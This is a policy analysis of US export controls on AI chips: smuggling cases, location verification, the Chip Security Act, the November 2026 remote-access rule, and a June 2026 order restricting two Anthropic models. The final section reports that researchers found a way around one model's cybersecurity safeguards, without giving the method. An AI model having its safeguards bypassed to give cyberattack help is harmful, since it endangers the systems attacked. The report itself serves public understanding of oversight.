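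Trade statistics suggest a much larger flow. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as customs offices assigning goods that pass through a port to different countries. Epoch AI claims only that the data is consistent with smuggling.

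In October 2026 Nvidia described the known diversion of chips as insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's list of cases, which adds up to about a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or made itself. Nvidia's claim would be more plausible if the allegations about Super Micro and Megaspeed both proved false, because the other cases total only about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

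### Operation Gatekeeper and the Super Micro case

In Operation Gatekeeper, American investigators broke up a network that was buying chips inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million in Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Wire transfers from China provided more than $50 million to fund the scheme. Investigators seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

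The $160 million includes attempted shipments, so it doesn't show how much reached China. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI believes that 1,776 chips from Hao Global arrived, and it counts only those. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $53 million, a third of the $160 million.

Prosecutors charged two other businessmen, who had not been convicted when the department announced the case in December 2025. One headed the American subsidiary of a large Chinese IT company, and the other owned a technology company in New York. According to the complaint against the New York businessman, his associates bought chips through intermediaries who claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries to which the chips could be exported without a licence. A sale within the United States isn't an export, so no licensing officer would have reviewed it, and only the supplier could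 have asked who the customer was.

The Supermicro case is about fifteen times as large by value. Prosecutors filed an indictment in a Manhattan federal court on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment charges three men with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence: a co-founder and senior vice-president of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. The Justice Department doesn't name the manufacturer, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) acknowledges that the men were associated with the company, which is not a defendant.

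According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men directed an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company was allegedly named as the end user in false documents but had the servers repackaged and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

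The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers the company bought, though many reports treat it as the amount smuggled. The only smuggled amount prosecutors specify is the $510 million, but they say that most of the servers went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumed that servers worth between half and all of the $2.5 billion went there.

Both the manufacturer and the Commerce Department tried to check that the servers were still in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that in August 2025 the defendants had thousands of non-working replicas set out in rented warehouses to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, and later reused some of them for a government inspection. If this is true, the people responsible for selling the servers knew the servers were no longer there and helped to defeat their own employer's checks. Vetting by the seller depends on its staff wanting to know the truth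 about the buyer.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is under criminal investigation in the United States. It was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with purchases of at least $4.6 billion. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring suggested chips were being diverted, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and the Justice Department then took over the case. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* takes this timeline from a November 2026 statement by the two departments.

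The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* points out. Megaspeed says it follows export law and will cooperate with American authorities.

Much of the public suspicion comes from a difference between two counts. According to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 might have gone to China, but they might also have been in storage, at a site that nobody checked, or with a lawful buyer. Epoch AI therefore assumed that anywhere from none to all of them were smuggled.

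Megaspeed's ownership is also unclear. C4ADS describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Such ties wouldn't prove smuggling, but a supplier would want to know about them before selling the company billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips.

Even the "no sell" list may have had little effect. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia put its parent company on the list. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to supply Megaspeed. If so, the government was allowing deliveries to a group it was investigating; otherwise, suppliers were checking the name on the order but not who owned the company. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has accused the department of delaying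 restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings.

### What the sellers needed to know

A buyer check would have had to identify the beneficial owner of each of these companies, the term export officials and banks use for whoever ultimately controls a company or profits from it. In Operation Gatekeeper, the source of the money was a better clue than the company register, because a small Houston business had received tens of millions of dollars from China. A supplier would see only the final payment, so it would have needed to ask the customer or the customer's bank where the money came from.

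Asking whether the order made sense would also have helped. According to the Super Micro indictment, the company in Southeast Asia didn't have room to store the servers it was ordering, or the capacity to use them. Because large data centres use a lot of electricity, a supplier could ask for the power contract and the building plans. Someone could forge these as well, but the local electricity company could confirm whether the contract existed.

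Even if a buyer answers accurately on the day of sale, the chips may be somewhere else later. Epoch AI's list includes a $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff, who wanted to see the equipment properly installed. Inspectors would need to return months later, with little warning, and match individual machines to the sales records. They would also have to switch the machines on and run a program, because a simple count could include replicas.

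The government has few people to carry out these checks. BIS had 11 export control officers posted abroad, according to a figure cited in Congress in February 2026, and they have to check other restricted goods as well as chips. Epoch AI estimates that the orders in the Super Micro case alone contained about 80,000 chips, or some 10,000 servers if each held eight. One officer could perhaps inspect a warehouse of these servers thoroughly, but not visit every buyer in Southeast Asia several times a year.

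BIS has caught more smugglers recently. According to the November statement, 17 people had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and penalties in all export control cases had risen 18-fold from the Biden years. But prosecutions come late. BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the public learned of the case, and most of the servers had allegedly left for China by then. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, another bill before Congress, would pay informants to report smuggling, which might expose cases sooner.

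IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares site visits with video tours, in which an auditor tells someone at the data centre where to point the camera. Video tours take less staff time but are easier to fake. IAPS suggests using automatic location checks on every chip and sending inspectors only where the results look wrong. That seems the most promising way to use the few officers available.

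### Measuring distance with a signal

Location verification, which Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed, means checking electronically where a chip is after its sale. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning is a poor choice because its signals are too easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data centre. The leading proposal instead measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

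A "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time taken sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km a millisecond through optical fibre. If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km away along the cable. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km a millisecond, the limit would be 600 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. A reply from Hainan would take at least about 20 milliseconds by fibre.

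A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less than a fast one. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away by fibre, a range that includes parts of southern China, but it could also be in Malaysia behind a congested network. A smuggler can delay a signal but can't make it arrive sooner, so changing the timing can't make a chip in China appear to be near Singapore. The method works best with many landmarks, because lawful owners then have one close enough for a clear result.

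A smuggler could still use another computer near the landmark to answer for the chip. To prevent this, the chip has to prove its identity with each reply. Modern AI chips can do this with a secret cryptographic key, and according to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. This protection works only while the key stays secret. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, accepts that software is easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware. But it argues that the operator of a large smuggled data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

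IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software version of the system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is very little compared with the value of the chips, although it presumably excludes the staff needed to investigate suspicious results.

A location check shows only where a working, connected chip is, not who is using it. A Chinese company could remotely train models on a chip that never leaves Malaysia. A chip also can't respond while it is in a box, so the method provides little information during shipping and storage, as IAPS notes. Diversion often happens at that stage. If the chip never responds again, it may be in China, in a warehouse or broken, and an official would have to find out which. A missing response is useful evidence only if someone has a record of every chip that should be responding.

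### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, free software that data-centre operators could choose to install to monitor their processors. Nvidia told Reuters that the software could show which country the processors were in. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as a program on each server that collects operating data and sends it to Nvidia. The software works with Hopper chips such as the H100, but it can provide cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

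Optional monitoring software does little to stop smuggling, because smugglers can choose not to install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software monitored more than 100,000 processors at the time. Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported more than that. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and didn't explain how it would verify locations. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery.

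Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to The Standard, it would require chipmakers to keep track of advanced processors sold abroad and to tell the government if they suspected that any had reached forbidden users.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its prospects were good. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final version, people familiar with the talks told Eastland. Congress still had to vote on the defence bill, which it has passed every year for about half a century.

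Companies may not have to use timed signals. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July version of the text, would also have allowed regular audits at the buyer's site, or certificates from an American company that kept control of the chips. Eastland describes the final bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. A company that relied on inventory counts could be deceived in the way alleged in the Super Micro case, where the alleged plan was for inspectors to count replicas. Infobae reports that timed signals are the hardest option to evade, and that a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found them the cheapest.

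In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. He acknowledges that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory still weakens the association's objection, at least for newer chips.

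Nvidia's main security objection is that tracking could give hackers or governments a way into its chips. Critics also compare tracking to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan for encryption hardware that officials could unlock. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, argues that the bill's text can't be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that might impair a chip. A timed signal reveals a chip's identity and approximate location but not what it is calculating. Still, the software that reports from every server must itself be secure, and a hacker who got into the system could learn where a country keeps its largest computers.

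The effect on privacy depends on how much the government asks for beyond a chip's location. The Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group, warns in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that one version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which could mean reporting what customers run on their chips. Foreign customers who already distrust American technology would have a much stronger reason to object to that than to a location check. The council fears these customers would turn to other suppliers. They would now have trouble finding one with enough chips of similar quality, but that may change.

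Sellers are more concerned about delay. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He worried that the new American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. A careful buyer in a region under suspicion might accept the extra work to prove where its chips are.

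Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. Officials could then disable a diverted chip as well as locate it, but supporters of the current bill have promised to avoid this kind of kill switch.

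## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced AI chips could apparently rent them lawfully in another country. American rules from October 2023 restricted exports of these chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but didn't explain whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only used it over a network. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for chips then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand becoming some of the largest importers. Smugglers probably moved some of those chips on to China, but Chinese developers needed smugglers less while renting seemed legal.

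The restriction on buying chips applied to Chinese companies abroad. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy even one H100, but could apparently rent large numbers of them from a local data centre without a licence.

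BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Its stated aim is to stop companies from China and other countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centres. To comply, a chip seller must learn who rents computing power from its customer, so this control on suppliers depends on monitoring buyers.

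In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that government departments disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

### What needs a licence

Under the main provision, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States that the exporter knows provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China. BIS decides applications case by case, so it can still approve large rentals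 to Chinese companies.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the speed scores, or total processing performance, of all the chips in question. An H100 scores about 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s, which would take 95 eight-chip servers. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough to reach it.

A covered company using a single cluster just below this threshold could train a good model, but one well short of the frontier. The 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek used for V3's final training run would take 757 H100s about 3,700 hours, or five months. A run of 10^26 operations, the scale of the largest in 2025, would take the same chips about ten years.

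WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer order more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence. But the comparison is loose, because the older allowance counted every restricted chip a buyer ordered, while the new threshold counts only computing power that covered companies can use. A site with 50,000 H100s stays below the new threshold if none of its work is for those companies.

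Operators could easily avoid the threshold by dividing a large customer's work among several buildings. The rule therefore counts "linked data centres" together. These are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, whether the links between them are physical or digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve covered companies from the rest.

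The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. Export law covers "in-country transfers" as well as exports, and BIS counts a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as such a transfer. If an operator in Thailand bought 1,000 H100s for local banks and later wants to rent 800 of them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence first, even though the chips stay in the same racks. This applies to whoever holds the chips, including a company that had no part in importing them. American export law often ignores small amounts of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster notes that this rule makes no such allowance.

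Some operators were already providing more than 12 million TPP to covered companies when the rule took effect. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. A Chinese video company could therefore use a large foreign cluster to choose which clips to show each viewer, but not to run a chatbot in the same app. This exemption is difficult to check, because chips that rank videos could train a language model later the same day, and ownership records wouldn't reveal the change.

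The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or moved within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the commerce secretary can add others. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. A Malaysian operator that serves only Malaysian hospitals therefore needs the licence, while an American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without it if its suppliers report. Both still need a licence if they provide too much computing power to covered companies.

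Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS had announced in July that it was easing export controls for the Emirates. The two decisions are compatible if the US government wants to allow more chip sales there, but only to operators it has already vetted.

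### Who has to know what

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't ignore obvious signs that a data centre serves Chinese developers. Until now, however, a seller with no information about the data centre's customers could plausibly claim not to know. The new rule makes that claim much harder to sustain because BIS expects an exporter to obtain the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) records and be able to produce them on request.

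The records must show whether persons in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. BIS included indirect ownership to stop companies escaping the rule through restructuring or spin-offs. A data centre that won't or can't provide enough information raises a red flag, and may lose its supply of chips. The exporter then counts as knowing about a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. An exporter that fails to ask for the information also loses its defence.

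The questions about ownership seem to cover more than the licence requirement does. If a Beijing fund holds 20 per cent of a start-up in Singapore, the data centre's records should show it, but that stake wouldn't normally make the fund the start-up's ultimate parent. Lawyers already describe the requirement's scope differently. WilmerHale defines covered companies by their headquarters and ultimate parents, whereas Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies that persons in an embargoed country own or control. A cautious seller will probably follow the broader reading.

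Even a full list of customers may not be enough. The rule covers access provided "to or for" a covered company, including through an intermediary. As Jones Day explains, an exporter also needs a licence if it knows that a customer will use the rented chips to train models for a covered company or supply models to one. A Japanese software company with no Chinese owners could still bring a data centre over the threshold by training a model for a client in Shanghai. The data centre would have to ask its customers about their clients, and would usually be unable to check the answers.

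An exporter who ships without a licence must still warn the buyer that any later change to the restricted use requires permission from BIS, and that the buyer must follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A buyer that later rents the chips to a Chinese developer therefore can't easily claim it didn't know the rule.

### A hypothetical order

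Suppose a data-centre operator in Osaka orders 50 servers from an American manufacturer. Each server holds eight Nvidia H200s, so the order contains 400 chips with a combined TPP of 6.3 million. Japan isn't one of the countries for which every order needs a licence, so the manufacturer has to look at the operator's customers.

The operator already rents 600 H100s, or 9.5 million TPP, to two companies based in Shanghai. It plans to rent 250 of the new chips to an AI start-up in Singapore and the other 150 to a Japanese carmaker. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking where each customer's ultimate parent is based and who benefits from the computing. The manufacturer asks for the operator's KYC records and finds that a Cayman Islands holding company owns the start-up and that a company in Shenzhen owns the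 holding company.

The start-up's 250 chips therefore count towards the threshold, adding about 4 million TPP and bringing the total for covered companies to 13.5 million. The manufacturer needs a licence for all 400 chips in the order because the data centre receiving them will exceed the 12 million limit, even though the order itself accounts for only half of that limit. If the start-up had no ties to an embargoed country, the total would stay at 9.5 million and the manufacturer could ship without a licence after giving the required warning.

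If the operator refused to say who owns the holding company, the manufacturer would have to find out another way, perhaps from a company register or the start-up's investors. Otherwise it would have to apply for a licence or turn down the order. If the operator offered to install the new servers in Nagoya, the manufacturer would need to know how the two sites were connected. Each site would be below the threshold on its own, but the rule would count them together if they shared workloads.

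The operator would also have to keep counting after delivery. If the start-up dropped out and a customer with no ties to embargoed countries took its place, the manufacturer could ship without a licence. But if that customer left six months later and the operator wanted to give all 250 chips to one of its Shanghai clients, the operator itself would need a licence. If the data centre were in Malaysia, the original order would need a licence even with no Chinese customers, unless the operator had an American parent company.

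### Earlier plans to check cloud customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Compute providers would check customers who used enough computing power to develop a frontier model, much as banks check their clients. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than a ban on selling chips, because a provider can limit or cut off a customer's access at any time.

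Egan and Heim wanted the threshold to change as AI developed, so that it covered the riskiest projects without burdening ordinary customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers, and the government would need enough expert staff to use those reports. They also called for other countries to adopt similar rules, because a customer whom American companies turned away could otherwise rent from a foreign provider.

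The US Commerce Department proposed a version of this in January 2024. The proposal combined a January 2021 presidential order on foreign hackers who rented American servers to launch attacks with President Biden's 2023 order on AI. According to *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024), American cloud companies and their American resellers would have needed a written programme for identifying customers and verifying who they were. For foreign customers, they would have recorded names, addresses, payment and contact details, the internet addresses used to log in, and the owners behind each company.

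Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, such as attempts to trick people into revealing passwords. National Law Review notes that this duty would have extended to their foreign resellers. The reports would have included details such as the training run's expected dates and number of operations. The department hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports.

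| | Egan and Heim's scheme (2023) | US cloud proposal (2024) | Remote-access rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks customers | Compute providers | American cloud companies and their resellers | Data centres outside the United States |
| Main concern | Anyone developing a frontier model | Foreign hackers and foreign developers of large models | Companies tied to Macau or 22 embargoed countries |
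| Information collected | Identity and amount of computing power | Identity, payment, login addresses, owners and large training runs | Headquarters, owners, amount of computing power and any work for covered companies |
| Who receives it | The government, for high-risk customers | The government, for large training runs | The chip seller, and BIS on request or with a licence application |
| Possible consequence | Limits on access or loss of it | Restrictions on particular customers or countries | A licence requirement for new chips or continued access |

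The 2026 rule differs most from the two earlier plans in who receives the information. Under those plans, the company renting out computing power would have reported directly to the government, which could have compared reports from different providers. Now a data centre mainly gives its records to the company selling it chips. That company wants to complete the sale, and BIS may not see the records unless it asks for them or someone applies for a licence. But the seller can withhold the next shipment, which gives a foreign data centre a stronger reason to cooperate than a request from an American official would.

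The rule also relies much less on knowing what customers do with the chips. Under the 2024 proposal, officials would have learned about individual training runs, even those by customers from friendly countries. The 2026 rule counts computing power the same way whether it is used to train a model or run one. This is simpler for data centre operators, who can read the number of chips from a contract without inspecting the customer's work. But a Chinese company also needs a licence to run models for foreign customers on a large foreign cluster, even though the rule's stated purpose is to stop training.

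### Whether BIS had the power to act

BIS previously advised that export rules didn't cover the rental of computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Lawyers have relied on this guidance for cloud computing in general. WilmerHale argues that the new rule creates a significant exception to the guidance and doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the power to impose every part of the rule.

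In the rule, BIS defends the control as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites a TechCrunch report for the phrase. On this view, BIS is regulating the chips rather than the rental service. It has long restricted goods according to their use, and renting chips to a Chinese developer is one possible use.

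That argument is fairly strong for new shipments, since BIS can refuse to let a chip leave the country for a forbidden use. It is weaker for an operator who installed chips years ago and was already renting them to Chinese customers when the rule took effect, because the operator hasn't exported anything or changed how the chips are used. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such an operator would violate by carrying on without a licence. Morrison Foerster says these operators risk "future export restrictions" under the rule. That risk may be enough to make them comply, because few data centres could stay competitive without new American chips.

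BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its powers by letting the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it hadn't become law when BIS issued its own rule. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

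Opponents can cite the unfinished bill and argue that an agency would hardly ask for a power it already had. BIS could answer that agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a disputed power to avoid lawsuits. The courts may not settle the matter soon, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency's decisions. A company might have to break the rule and contest the penalty to get a ruling.

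BIS's most contentious claim is that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" already covered some rentals. In its view, an exporter needed a licence if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than 50 per cent of the computing power. BIS adds that companies that violated this requirement should report themselves.

This reading fits the words of the 2023 rule reasonably well. If a Malaysian company buys 5,000 chips under a contract to rent all of them to one developer in Beijing, it is natural to say the chips are for that developer. But the reading is hard to reconcile with the older guidance on cloud services, and the 2023 rule didn't mention a 50 per cent test. National Law Review treats the claim as a surprise for companies that thought they were obeying the law. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data centres "contestable".

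A seller who supplied such a data centre in 2024 now has to decide whether to report the sale. Reporting it could reduce any penalty, but would mean admitting a violation under an interpretation that a court might reject. If the seller stays silent and BIS later finds the contract, the penalty could be larger. The interpretation could also help officials pursue companies that built their business around Chinese tenants, without having to show that any chip crossed into China.

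### Splitting demand, and who bears the cost

The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, rather than to each customer. Ten Chinese companies that each rent 100 H100s at the same site would together exceed it. But one Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in all, without exceeding the threshold at any site, as long as none of the operators had other covered customers.

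BIS's interpretation of the 2023 rule makes splitting a little harder. If the Chinese company used more than half of any site's computing power, the exporter might have needed a licence even below 12 million TPP. The company would therefore look for sites with at least 1,400 H100s each, so that 700 chips were no more than half. Many commercial data centres are that large.

Splitting works well for running a finished model, because a few servers can answer a request without exchanging data with other sites. It works less well for training a large model, because connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. A developer who found a way to train across all ten sites would probably turn them into linked data centres. But each operator might see only one modest customer, much as the factories that supplied A. Q. Khan saw only orders for parts. BIS could detect the arrangement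 by combining the operators' customer records, but the rule doesn't require operators to submit them routinely. The 2024 proposal would have suited this case somewhat better if the providers were American, because each would have had to report a large training run it knew about.

A dishonest customer can more simply rent through a company whose ownership papers look clean. The new presumption about missing information doesn't help when a data centre has a complete file of false answers. A front that only rents computing power would also be harder to expose than the alleged front in the Super Micro case, because an inspector would find every chip in the right place. The inspector would need payment records and login data to find out who was using the chips.

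BIS has few inspectors abroad, so it will depend heavily on sellers and foreign governments. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further chip controls and a lower status in the American export system. Foreign companies involved in evasion could end up on the Entity List. Malaysia seems to be responding to the concern about evasion. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. These figures would help to find missing chips but wouldn't show who is renting the rest.

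Honest companies also have to pay for the checks. A large cloud company already has lawyers and customer-screening software, but a small operator may need to pay for both. Operators may also be reluctant to show their customer lists to a chip supplier that does business with their competitors. The total cost will be hard to estimate until companies have applied the rule for a few months, but the presumption against incomplete records will probably lead some sellers to drop small foreign buyers rather than investigate them.

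The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in some countries to have their advanced processors made abroad. BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from getting restricted chips from foreign factories, so it has narrowed the ways a factory can show that a design doesn't need a licence. Holland & Knight warns that this will immediately disrupt Israeli designers who don't already have BIS approval.

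The new licence requirement doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there hasn't been exported. National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't cover computing power rented from them either. A Chinese company that needs a licensed supplier to rent 800 H100s in Osaka could therefore rent the same number in Texas without triggering the rule, though other American restrictions, such as those on helping foreign military intelligence, would still apply. The 2024 proposal would have required the Texas provider to identify the customer and report any large training run that could aid cyberattacks.

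## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

A company that can't buy or rent enough chips can still pay to use a model that someone else trained. The US government restricted this route for the first time on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut the models down for everyone.

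### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

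At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Business Standard carries Bloomberg's account of the letter. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models that night but kept older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8, running.

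Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. Fable 5 stayed blocked. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners, as Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI agreed but said this shouldn't become the normal way to release a model.

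On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### The dispute and the settlement

Lutnick gave no reason for the order in his first letter. The fullest explanation came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, whose account appears in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the result was a usable cyber weapon and called the order a last resort. Lawrence reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

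Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the older Haiku 4.5, could produce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, so they don't settle the dispute.

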